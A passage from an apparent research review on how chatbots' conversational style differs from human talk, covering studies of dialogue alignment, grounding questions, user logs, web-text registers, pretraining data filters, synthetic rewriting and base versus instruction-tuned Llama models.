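ChatGPT comes close to the human level on all three measures. It exceeds that level only in meaning, and that lead disappears once the shuffled scores are subtracted, leaving both ChatGPT and the callers with a gain of 0.060. In grammar and words, ChatGPT gains less than the callers do, so its replies resemble the previous line partly because they would resemble almost any line. Llama 2 gains more than people on every measure. But when French and colleagues read 100 transcripts, they found that it sometimes just wrote "Uh-huh" or copied the previous line. They rated its replies below 3.5 out of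 5, compared with 4.37 for ChatGPT's.

The same models did not adjust to children as parents do. In recordings of parents with children aged two to three and a half, the parents' word score was 0.278, well above the Switchboard callers' score. ChatGPT scored only 0.190.

These replies only partly show a chatbot's default voice. The researchers told the models roughly how many words the human reply had, because replies in earlier trials were too long. They used only replies of at least three words, which excluded most backchannels. They also had ChatGPT try again, up to five times, when its reply contained terms such as "language model" or "clarify", which removed some of the most assistant-like answers.

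*Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction* (Maitra, French and von der Wense, 2025) examines what inserted turns do rather than how they are worded. The researchers gave 30 lines of a Switchboard call to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, then used a classifier to label the next turn by type, such as opinion, question or backchannel. Opinions made up about 36 percent of the models' turns and 24 percent of the callers'. Yes-or-no questions made up 27 to 29 percent of the models' turns and 18 percent of the callers'. Plain factual statements were half as common in the models' turns as in the callers'.

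Maitra and colleagues say the models produce too few backchannels, but they report rates of 12 to 14 percent for the models and 12 percent for the callers. In a separate test of how well the models predicted the real next line, backchannels were among the hardest turns to predict. The percentages may be based on very little data. Eleven of the twelve are almost exact multiples of one seventeenth or one twenty-second, as they would be if each came from about 20 turns, although the researchers started with 1,000 transcripts.

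When the models were given only ten lines of the call, they kept expressing surprise whatever the topic, with replies such as "Oh wow, that's surprising". They did this noticeably less when given 30 lines. Some of a chatbot's enthusiasm may therefore be filler for when it has little to respond to, as is usually the case at the start of a chat.

### Why generated calls show more linguistic alignment

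In the generated phone calls, GPT-4's similarity in meaning was about 40 percent higher than the callers', whereas ChatGPT's was 10 percent higher in the other study. The two studies' raw scores are on different scales, since Switchboard callers average about 0.16 for grammar in one and 0.44 in the other, but the difference between the two gaps still needs an explanation.

The fact that GPT-4 was talking to a copy of itself may not explain its result, because Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, also paired a model with itself and found roughly human levels of adaptation. They gave GPT-4o 17 personas with different ways of speaking and had every pair discuss what makes a day a good day. Then they took grammatical rules that one speaker used in the second half of a conversation and checked whether the other speaker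 had used them in the first half. For comparison, they looked for the same rules in the first half of an unrelated conversation. For a rule of average frequency, being in the same conversation raised the odds of a match by about 22 percent for GPT-4o and 26 percent for Switchboard callers.

The length of GPT-4's turns is an explanation that fits the results better. GPT-4o's turns in the persona conversations were about as long as Switchboard's, and French and colleagues had asked for human-length replies. The choice of measure also affects the results. Both studies with near-human results compared each conversation with a chance baseline, and Kandra and colleagues also allowed for how many different rules a speaker used. The comparison of generated calls made neither adjustment.

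This doesn't fully rule out the partner as a cause. None of these studies changed only the partner while holding the model, turn length and measure constant. Some models, such as Llama 2, also over-align with a human partner even at a requested length.

### Base models that follow the dialogue too closely

In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth had a model take over one speaker's part from the sixth turn on and left the other speaker's lines unchanged. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Both versions received the same instruction to continue the conversation, which avoids a common weakness in comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning.

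The base models often adapted more than people did. In DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations written by English learners, about 76 percent of the words in a human reply had not occurred in the previous turn, compared with 66 to 69 percent for the base models, which reused more of their partner's words. The figure for the tuned models was 70 to 76 percent, and three of the four tuned Gemma models did not differ reliably from people. Blevins and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches models to keep a text consistent with what came before, while later training encourages them to add something new.

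Names were an exception. The tuned models' proper-noun overlap with the previous turn was 2.5 to 4.6 times the human level in DailyDialog and 2 to 4 times in film scripts, while the base models stayed fairly close to the human level. In radio interviews, the tuned models repeated names no more than people did. Larger models seemed to adapt slightly less on most measures, but none of the correlations with size was statistically significant.

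The base models' replies stayed close to the dialogue, which counts against the idea that web text by itself imposes an informational style. This isn't proof, because the study measured how well a reply matched the previous turn, not how informational the reply was.

The dialogues also limit what one can conclude about talk, because none of them is spontaneous. Besides the learners' conversations, the researchers used film scripts and interviews from the American broadcaster NPR. In the film scripts, the original replies matched the previous line's function words (such as pronouns, articles and prepositions) better than random lines did in only one of nine categories. A model that exceeds this baseline has adapted more than film characters do, but it may still have adapted less than a person does on the phone. The researchers also cut every reply off at 40 tokens, which ruled out long, explanatory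 answers. Their example prompt labels the speakers as user and assistant, even though the "assistant" is a hotel guest ordering breakfast.

### Chatbots with real users

Blevins's later study, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, moves to conversations that really took place. WildChat contains about a million chats between ChatGPT and people who agreed to share them, and the study samples up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. Since the two sides may adapt to different degrees, it scores each side separately. For a feature such as negation, the score is

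P(reply has the feature | previous message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

A positive score means that a speaker uses the feature more often than usual after the other speaker has used it.

By their adaptation scores, people adapt to a chatbot about as much as to each other, while the chatbot adapts far more. In English, ChatGPT averaged 0.068 for function words and its users 0.035. People talking to people scored 0.036 in DailyDialog and about 0.02 in a collection of technical support chats. For common nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442, its users 0.141, and people talking to people 0.10 to 0.13. ChatGPT adapted more than its users in all eight languages, and the scores showed no consistent trend as conversations went on.

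Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, partly from the same logs. They compared how often the two sides used each category of function word over a whole conversation:

match = 1 − |rate of user − rate of chatbot| ÷ (rate of user + rate of chatbot)

The average match in WildChat was about 0.68, and most models in a second collection of logs scored between 0.63 and 0.70. The manual for the word-counting software gives 0.83 to 0.94 as typical of human conversation.

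Both results can be true because a chatbot can respond strongly to the user's choice of words and still write in a very different register. In an invented example, personal pronouns make up 12 percent of a user's words and 3 percent of a chatbot's, so their match is only 0.40. But if 90 percent of the chatbot's replies to messages with a pronoun contain one, compared with 80 percent of its replies overall, its adaptation score is 0.10, well above the human averages. Adaptation scores are therefore a poor measure of informational style.

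Each study's comparison with people is weak. Durandard and colleagues took their human range from the manual, not from similar human chats, and the measure depends heavily on the text. The Gemma and Llama experiment applied nearly the same formula to single turns, and its human replies matched the previous turn at only about 0.53. The WildChat study's English chats average about 2,560 tokens, while the DailyDialog conversations average about 130. A long answer has many more chances to repeat a noun from the question, and an answer about a car can hardly avoid the word "car". The noun score of 0.442 therefore probably exaggerates how much ChatGPT copies people's vocabulary, and the gap in function words is better evidence. Both sets of WildChat results also come only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

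### Checking what the other person means

People in conversation also check that they understand each other, which linguists call grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied three ways of doing so: follow-up questions, clarifying questions, and turns that only acknowledge what the other person said. They took written conversations in which one person was a supporter, a teacher or a persuader, and had GPT-3.5 write each of that person's turns, given the real conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then classified the turns. The table gives the percentage of turns of each kind, first for people and then for GPT-3.5.

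| Setting | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements only | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9, 10.8 | 12.9, 1.1 | 3.1, 0.0 |
| English lessons | 12.0, 11.6 | 16.6, 5.7 | 3.8, 0.6 |
| Persuading someone to donate | 8.2, 1.7 | 6.1, 1.8 | 0.3, 0.0 |

Averaged over the acts and settings, GPT-3.5 produced 77.5 percent fewer of these turns than people did. In one lesson, a student says they are the leader of the class, something like a president or mayor. The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead replies that this is great to hear and that leading a class is a big responsibility. The reply contains praise and a general statement of fact, but no question to find out what the student meant.

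Models do not avoid questions in every setting. They asked too many in generated phone calls and in the turns inserted into Switchboard. The role probably matters, because a model playing a stranger on the phone has to keep the conversation going, while one playing a supporter can supply an answer. The classification also matters, because each turn received only one label, so a question at the end of a paragraph of advice might not be counted.

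To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B themselves. They saved ten versions during supervised fine-tuning and ten more during preference tuning, then checked how often each version used a grounding act in the same places as the human supporter. More supervised fine-tuning made no detectable difference to this agreement, but more preference tuning reduced it for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

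Preference tuning reduced some kinds of grounding but not others. Follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 percent of turns, while acknowledgements rose from 12 to 19 percent, above the human 13 percent. Clarifying questions stayed near zero. The damage was mostly to timing, since the preference-tuned model acknowledged more often overall but less often where a person would have. In another set of models, which other researchers had trained on human feedback, grounding acts became rarer, by 7 or 12 percent on average depending on the method, and agreement with the human supporters fell by about 40 percent.

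The preference data may partly explain this. Questions appeared in 13.8 percent of the preferred replies and 18.4 percent of the rejected ones, so training toward the preferred replies would discourage asking. Prompting GPT-3.5 to ask questions and show empathy made it ask too often. Its follow-ups rose to 42 percent of turns, one and a half times the human supporters' rate, while its agreement with them rose only slightly. Even two people don't agree very closely on when to ask, so no model should be expected to match one supporter turn for turn.

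Logs of real users show a related pattern. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat with conversations in which a person played the assistant. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. In the researchers' illustration, a chatbot asked to write a story gives the steps for planning one and then an example. That reply is a fairly pure case of instruction-like phrasing, though some of the excess in the logs may have been of other kinds.

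Chatbots produce too many acknowledgements in these logs, although GPT-3.5 produced too few in the support conversations. Most of this difference comes from how the two studies define an acknowledgement. The earlier study counted only turns that were entirely acknowledgement, while the later one also counts "I understand" or a restated request at the start of an answer. Chatbots use acknowledgements to introduce something longer, as they did with "oh" in the generated phone calls.

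Shaikh and colleagues also found that chatbots asked for clarification in 2 percent of turns, the same rate as people playing assistants. Their report that chatbots ask a third as often as humans compares the chatbots with their users. A better sign of trouble is that users reworded a request or corrected a misunderstanding in about 23 percent of their turns with chatbots, compared with 7 percent when the assistant was a person. The tasks differed, and requests to a chatbot may be harder to interpret, but in that case the chatbots should have asked for clarification more often than the human assistants did.

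The model-written meetings of Kamoi and colleagues contained almost no misunderstandings, which would leave little to clarify. Interruptions were similarly scarce, and the evidence on them is firmer. Human annotators agreed well on which conversations had more interruptions, but their counts of misunderstandings were essentially unrelated to each other. In a test sample, the annotators marked about 33 interruptions where the automatic judge found 12, so the reported human rate is probably too low. Replies inserted into real dialogues can't show whether models interrupt, because a model that receives a finished turn has nobody to interrupt.

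### Models in the user's role

Researchers have also used the logs for the reverse experiment, in which the model writes the human's part. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave models a WildChat user's first message and the chatbot's answer, and asked them to write the user's next message. They tried dozens of prompts on nine open models, then used the best prompts with three of the models on 100,000 conversations. They compared each real message with its imitations on 21 measures, including length, punctuation, politeness and grammar.

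The models' imitations corresponded only weakly to the users' real messages, but so did those of 12 people who tried the same task. People were no better than the models on vocabulary, meaning or style, which suggests that much of a stranger's next message is unpredictable. People did better on grammar, and much better at judging when the user would stop. The models kept the conversation going in 87 to 99 percent of cases and were worse than chance at predicting its end. Chatbots evidently tend to prolong conversations even when they aren't playing the assistant.

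The prompt mattered more than the model. Some prompts included an instruction to drop polite, flowery language, and the worst-performing prompt was one of these. All the models did best when the user's first message was polite, long and free of typing errors, like a chatbot's own writing. In the 2026 version of the paper, Ivey and colleagues conclude that models reproduce only a narrow range of human dialogue.

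### How people write to a chatbot

The real users' messages in these logs also differ from ordinary human talk. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human agents with messages sent to a chatbot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness, 5.3 percent higher for grammatical fluency and 1.4 percent higher for variety of vocabulary. The two sets did not differ reliably in how informative, clear or emotional they were.

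The data are private Amazon records, and the study does not report assigning customers at random to a person or a chatbot, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of problems people brought to each. It also relies on a single model to measure politeness. Still, the result is compatible with the finding that users adapt to ChatGPT as they would to a person. The adaptation score subtracts each side's usual habits, so someone who is curt with a chatbot throughout can still count as adapting if they use "not" more often after the chatbot has used it.

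A chatbot can therefore look unusually wordy and polite in a log partly because its user is being unusually brief. The difference between how people write to chatbots and to human agents also affects software trained on one kind of conversation and used on the other. Zhang and Yu trained a model to recognize what customers wanted from their messages to human agents, then tested it on messages to chatbots. Its accuracy rose by 2.9 percent when they added both blunter and more polished rewrites of the training messages, but fell when they trained it on only the blunt rewrites or only the polished ones.

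## What the training text contains, and what changing it does

What a model could learn from pretraining depends on what people have put online and what developers keep. The web includes forum arguments, product reviews, advertisements and song lyrics, and developers discard much of its text before training. The usual explanation, that chatbots get their informational style from web text, is therefore incomplete.

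### Registers on the English web

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a very large collection of English web pages that a classifier had labeled by register. They trained a separate small model on each register and averaged its accuracy over nine benchmarks, which are standard multiple-choice tests. The table lists the nine main registers by size, with each share given as a percentage of their combined total.

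| Register | Typical pages | Tokens (billions) | Share | Accuracy of a model trained on it alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 | 24 | 43.7 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 | 19 | 44.1 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 | 15 | 39.3 |
| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 | 15 | 44.7 |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 | 11 | 43.1 |
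| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 | 11 | 37.4 |
| How-to instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 | 4 | 44.7 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 | 1 | 42.2 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 | 1 | 35.8 |

About 1 percent of the web text is classified as spoken, and most of that is interviews and speeches. A speech has only one speaker, and an interviewer mainly asks questions, so little of this text is likely to resemble a casual chat between two strangers.

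The shares are only a rough guide, because a page can have several labels or none. A subtype can also have a higher count than the main register it belongs to. For example, descriptions of a thing or a person have 781 billion tokens, but informational description, the register that includes them, is listed with 695 billion.

Wikis and information sites account for only a quarter of the total, but dense writing makes up more than that. News, which Myntti and colleagues class as narrative, has 404 billion tokens, and press reportage is well towards the informational pole of Biber's first dimension. Forum text is more involved, and there is ten times as much of it as spoken text. A model trained on all of this would learn from plenty of informal writing but hardly any informal speech.

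### Training on one register at a time

The models in this experiment had 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and trained on up to 100 billion tokens each. Among the main registers, models trained on how-to pages and opinion pieces tied for the highest accuracy. The subtype of descriptions did slightly better, at 45.2 percent. The best category was a hybrid of pages that the classifier had labeled as both how-to instructions and informational description. It reached 46.5 percent, compared with 45.7 for a random sample of the whole collection. These pages combine explanation with instructions, much as chatbot answers do.

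Myntti and colleagues then mixed registers in equal parts. A mixture of how-to pages, descriptions and the hybrid reached 46.6 percent accuracy. Adding opinion raised this to 47.5, and adding narrative as well brought it to 47.2. Accuracy fell to 46.4 when they added forum discussion and was 46.5 after they added spoken text too, so the whole drop came with the forum text. The total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so each addition left less room for the other registers, and forum text may have been less useful than what it replaced. The researchers trained only one model per mixture, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

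A second experiment, *BeyondWeb* (2025), found instead that more conversational text helped. This study of synthetic training data, by the company DatologyAI, estimates that 3.67 percent of a general web collection is conversational. Raising that share improved benchmark performance by up to 0.9 percentage points, with little further gain beyond 20 percent. The two results can both be right, because the conversational pages in *BeyondWeb* replaced random web text, including advertisements and machine translation, while the forum pages in the other experiment replaced text from registers chosen for their high scores. The studies also used different classifiers and may define conversation differently.

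Neither experiment measured how the models write. The nine benchmarks test things like school science, physical common sense and picking a sensible ending for a passage. Myntti and colleagues point out that a model trained on lyrics is bound to look bad when no test covers poetry. The same applies to small talk, because the benchmarks give no credit for saying "uh-huh" at the right moment. The results are therefore weak evidence about voice, but they help explain which text developers select, because developers judge training text by much the same tests.

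### How filters choose the text

Developers commonly compare collections of text by training a small model on each and treating the collection whose model scores highest on benchmarks as the best in quality. To examine what this procedure favors, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, comment sections and academic writing. They then trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would produce the best score on a given test.

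The predicted mixture depended heavily on the test. For MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it contained much more science and technology, academic writing and question-and-answer pages. For HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, it contained far more tutorials. Wettig and colleagues conclude that "data quality" depends on the choice of tests. Selecting text for these two tests increases the share of explanation and instruction, which chatbots are said to overdo.

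Two filters show how this works in practice. The first produced FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages. Its developers had the chat model Llama 3 70B Instruct rate pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes. *EngGPT2* (2026), which documents a model trained partly on this collection, reports that they used 450,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 5, and that a cutoff at 3 removed about 92 percent of the text. That left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cutoff at 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, about four times as many.

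The second filter comes from DataComp-LM, or DCLM, a project for comparing training collections. It is a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of words. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports training it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of requests and answers that Wettig and colleagues describe as mostly GPT-4 conversations. The rest were questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its highest-rated answer.

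The DCLM filter therefore favors pages that resemble a chatbot's answer or a popular explanation. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that count most in a page's favor, including "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally", "assistant.", "Question:" and "AI". *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the filter's good examples are mainly instructions and answers, rather than encyclopedic or book-like prose. This complicates the usual explanation because such a filter, like midtraining, exposes a model to assistant-like writing before assistant training begins. Instruction-like phrasing could come from that earlier exposure as easily as the informational style could.

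Both filters increase the share of knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer pages, but they differ in how much of their benefit comes from this shift. Wettig and colleagues matched each filter's mix of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category. For FineWeb-Edu, this reproduced 84 percent of the average improvement in scores, so "quality" there is largely a matter of subject and type of page. For DCLM it reproduced 35 percent, so that filter must depend more on which pages it picks within each category.

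The same study also reports perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, which is closer to voice than any test score. On held-out text, a model trained on the unfiltered pages had a perplexity of 12.1, while models trained on the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu selections had 14.0 and 14.7. Those two models had been trained on a narrower range of writing and were worse at predicting text outside it. But perplexity doesn't show what sort of writing a model would produce, and these models were small, with 1 billion parameters.

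DCLM retains more comment sections and creative writing than FineWeb-Edu. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a family of small open models, credits DCLM with "more diverse, conversational styles" and reports that a mixture of 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM combined the strengths of both. Some later developers applied both filters to the same pages. *IMU-1* (2026) describes running the educational classifier on text that had already passed the DCLM filter, with a stricter cutoff in the second stage of training. A page must then both resemble a chatbot's answer and be educational, and a comment like "Oh no, the squirrels got mine too" would probably fail both tests.

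These collections are open, but the largest companies rarely publish theirs. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, however, the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 also classified pages by educational content for their unpublished data.

### Text that models have rewritten

Besides selecting web pages for training, developers increasingly have a model rewrite them. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) was an early example. Its premise was that the web has too little text in question-and-answer or conversational form, which is mainly how people use language models. One of its prompts asked for a paraphrase in high-quality English "as in sentences on Wikipedia". *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) uses a similar pair of methods, turning pages into either clear, well-structured prose or a "conversational question-answering format". The word "conversational" is misleading, because the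 new text has questions and answers but lacks features of human conversation such as changes of subject and "uh-huh".

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many kinds of rewriting under the same conditions. For each kind, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on half rewritten and half original text, then averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The table shows these averages for some of the kinds. The same small model did all of this rewriting, using the same pages. The reference point is the DCLM collection without any rewriting.

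| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Math problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM, not rewritten | 13.77 |
| Wikipedia style | 13.14 |

Rewriting pages as problems, answers or steps helped, but rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia did not. Repeated runs of the same setup varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so the smaller gaps are uncertain, but it is fairly clear that instruction-like text improves benchmark scores at least as much as encyclopedic text does. Part of the gain may come from the text's resemblance to the tests, which also consist of questions with answers. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing good training text with text in the format of the benchmark.

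They built FinePhrase, an open collection of 486 billion tokens, with the four formats they had designed themselves (math problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions). Commercial projects are larger. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes combining more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion tokens of selected web text for Arcee AI's Trinity models. K2-Horizon's developers generated about the same amount of synthetic text.

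The models that do the rewriting are instruction-tuned, so some of their habits, such as repetitive openings, could enter the next model's pretraining. In a sample of 10,000 math problems written by a Qwen 3 model, 7,619 began with "Problem:". More uniform output tended to make worse training data, which gives developers a reason to avoid it. Rewriting seems less likely to pass on the eager tone, because the prompts ask for tutorials and tables, and a table has no obvious place for enthusiastic praise.

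Original web text is still useful for training. Models trained only on rewritten tutorials scored 12.32, compared with 14.30 for those trained on a half-and-half mixture of tutorials and original web text. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of language on the web, which the rewriting model fails to reproduce. Scores fell mainly on tests of everyday common sense and sentence completion. If rewriting removes the variety that helps models on those tests, it probably removes informal phrasing too, although the researchers did not count it.

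Web pages that people have copied from chatbots are another possible source of assistant-like text. EngGPT2's educational pages come from web snapshots taken between 2021 and 2025, when chatbots came into wide use. A filter that selects text resembling GPT-4's answers would presumably let copied pages through more easily than most. But the DCLM filter gives high weight to "assistant." and "AI" because its training examples were chatbot conversations, so those weights don't show how much of the web chatbots have written.

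### The shortage of recorded conversation

Developers could add transcripts to make up for the lack of talk in web text, but there are not many to add. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Evaluation of Conversational Language Competence in Data-Efficient LLMs*, say that researchers can assemble about 10 million tokens of real spoken conversation for English, French, Mandarin and a few other languages, but not yet 100 million. FineWeb-Edu is 130,000 times as large as a 10-million-token collection.

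The available transcripts also leave things out. Wang and colleagues note that many omit at least some fillers such as "um". Others record calls on topics the researchers assigned, which can limit what people say. The linguists Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld have shown why such details matter by comparing conversation across languages. *Can language models trained on written monologue learn to predict spoken dialogue?*, by Umair, Mertens and colleagues, cites figures from their work showing that signals such as "mhm" make up about 21 percent of turns in Korean but only 9 percent in English. Korean listeners also more often produce them while the other person is still talking. A transcript that prints one turn after another loses that overlap, and a corpus of English alone would teach a model the wrong rate for Korean.

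Film subtitles are much easier to obtain, but they are a poor substitute. *Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* (2023) compares them with recordings of real conversation. According to a summary by Umair and colleagues, subtitles contain less verbal feedback, and that feedback is more negative. When two conversational programs trained on subtitles talked to each other, the rate and tone of their feedback matched the subtitles rather than human conversation. Unlike the benchmark studies, this is direct evidence that the composition of training text can shape how a model talks.

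Wang and colleagues tested the effect of real transcripts on a small scale by training models from scratch on about 10 million words of either conversation or Wikipedia-style text (5 million characters for Mandarin). Each test item paired a real stretch of conversation with a copy in which the researchers had replaced a word such as "oh" with another such as "well", or moved an "um". A model passed if it gave the real version the higher probability. The models trained on conversation did better in nearly every comparison, but their advantage was smaller for words like "because" and "so", which people use in much the same way in writing.

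This supports the idea that training text partly explains the missing "oh"s. However, XLM-RoBERTa, a much larger model trained on ordinary web data, did about as well as the small conversational models and was slightly better at placing fillers. A model can apparently learn something about talk from enough web text, which fits the evidence that base models stay fairly close to human style. The test also covers only recognition, and a model that recognizes a well-placed "oh" may still not write one.

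Silem, Fleig and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on production in *Evaluating Spoken Language Features in Conversational Models*. They gave GPT-2, a base model from 2019, the first seven turns of recorded video chats and let it continue. Short feedback turns such as "yeah" made up 12.8 percent of its turns, compared with 24.0 percent in the recordings. After further training on the same collection of video chats, the rate rose to 35.5 percent. A French model went from 3.0 to 41.8 percent, twice the rate in its training conversations. Further training also made the placement of fillers and repeated words more human. Adding speech to the training text thus changes how a model talks, but it can make the model overuse some features of speech, as when GPT-4.1 learned to fill a meeting with "Exactly" and "Okay".

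### Predicting who would say what

In conversation, people expect different things from different speakers. Umair and colleagues tested whether a model trained mostly on written monologue can learn this. They gave GPT-2 further training on transcripts of either five or 28 conversations between students. A second version, TurnGPT, also received an explicit signal of who was speaking at each word.

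Each test item had two turns. In one item, the first speaker asks, "Why'd you turn off the AC?" The reply "Sam did" makes sense from the other person but not from the one who asked, while "I'm hot" is plausible as an addition by the person asking but odd as an answer. The researchers kept the words the same, changed who said them, and measured the model's surprisal for the second turn. Surprisal is the negative of the sum of log probabilities that pretraining maximizes, so unlikely words give a high value. A model that keeps track of speakers should have higher surprisal when the wrong person speaks. GPT-2, trained on 28 conversations, did so when the second turn came from a new speaker, averaging 25.97 for implausible turns and 24.82 for plausible ones. When the same person continued, the order was reversed, with averages of 25.81 for implausible turns and 26.88 for plausible ones, although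 the evidence for that reversal was weak. Telling the model explicitly who was speaking did not help. TurnGPT distinguished plausible from implausible speakers less well than GPT-2 did.

In an earlier experiment, people listened to the same items and pressed a button when they expected the second turn to end. They were more accurate when the right person was speaking. They tended to respond earlier to turns for which TurnGPT's surprisal was higher, the opposite of what would be expected if the model predicted turns as people do.

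Umair and colleagues take this as a sign that models trained on written monologue do not reproduce the dynamics of spoken dialogue. The experiment shows that these models failed, but not that written pretraining was the reason, because there was no comparison model pretrained on speech. The speaker changed after about 80 percent of turns in the training conversations but after only half of the first turns in the test, which may be why the models did worse when one person kept talking. GPT-2 is also tiny and old by current standards. The researchers argue that larger models do not necessarily predict human behavior better, but only a test of newer models could settle that.

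Wang and colleagues propose pretraining models on natural conversation, but acknowledge that transcripts are several orders of magnitude scarcer than written monologue. In *BeyondWeb*, making a fifth of the text conversational gave most of the benefit. Even in a modest 100-billion-token training run, a fifth is 20 billion tokens, or 2,000 times the 10 million that Wang and colleagues consider obtainable.

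### Advertisements and reviews as a source of enthusiasm

Web text might also contribute to the eager tone. Commercial sites and opinion, which includes reviews, each make up about 15 percent of the register counts, and both contain a lot of praise. "I'd be very happy to help you design a squirrel-proof layout" could appear on a garden center's website. But advertisements mostly praise the product, while chatbots praise the user's question or plan, so a model would have to transfer the enthusiasm from one to the other.

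Data selection probably reduces the influence of commercial text. The model that Myntti and colleagues trained only on such text scored 39.3 percent, the third-lowest result, and a filter for educational value is unlikely to keep advertisements. Reviews may be kept more often, since adding opinion text to the training mixture raised the model's score by about a point.

These models are the closest thing to a test of the idea, but the researchers scored them only on benchmarks and never examined their tone. With little extra work, they could have the model trained on commercial text, the one trained on opinion and the one trained on the random sample continue the same everyday conversations, then count the compliments and offers of help in each. If the first two produced no more of these than the third, advertisements and reviews would be an unlikely source of the eager tone.

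## The same model before and after instruction tuning

A chatbot and its base model were pretrained on the same web pages. If the chatbot's writing is more informational than the base model's in the same situation, those pages can't fully explain the difference. Comparing the two is therefore the strongest available test of whether a trait comes from pretraining or from instruction tuning. This comparison also measures how the models write, which most of the experiments on training text did not.

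Researchers can compare a model before and after instruction tuning only if the developer publishes both versions. Meta publishes both for its Llama models, while OpenAI offers its recent GPT models only in tuned form, so much of the evidence comes from Llama.

### Continuing a human passage

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 English texts of six kinds: academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, podcast transcripts, and television and film scripts. They took two successive passages of about 500 words from each text, gave the first to six models and had each model write about 500 words more. The second passage was the human continuation, for comparison with the models' versions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A program then counted 66 of Biber's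 grammatical features in every passage.

The table shows some of the results for the larger models. The human column gives occurrences per 1,000 words, and the other columns give each model's rate as a percentage of the human rate. The examples are made up.

| Feature | Example | Human | Llama 3 70B base | Llama 3 70B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "**Hoping to scare them**, she bought a plastic owl." | 1.7 | 102% | 261% | 527% |
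| "That" clauses as subject | "I saw the squirrel **that ate them**." | 2.1 | 68% | 173% | 263% |
| Nominalizations | "The plants need **protection**." | 14.6 | 91% | 151% | 214% |
| Paired words or phrases | "She bought **nets and fences**." | 6.1 | 97% | 170% | 194% |
| Adjectives before a noun | "They like **ripe** tomatoes." | 43.8 | 83% | 104% | 150% |
| Prepositional phrases | "It sat **on the fence**." | 98.0 | 90% | 100% | 118% |
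| Passives without an agent | "The tomatoes **were eaten**." | 7.8 | 98% | 89% | 53% |
| First person pronouns | "**I** gave up." | 35.3 | 127% | 108% | 62% |
| Second person pronouns | "Do **you** grow any?" | 15.7 | 110% | 81% | 52% |
| Contractions | "They**'re** gone." | 18.1 | 129% | 139% | 60% |
| "Because" | "I quit **because** of them." | 1.5 | 105% | 38% | 20% |
| Amplifiers | "It was **absolutely** bare." | 2.1 | 85% | 45% | 46% |

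GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, or about nine per 1,000 words. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) at 2.1 times the human rate. Llama 3 70B Instruct used four in one sentence about environmental schemes: "deforestation", "destruction", "pollution" and "consumption". The Llama base model used both features about as often as people did.

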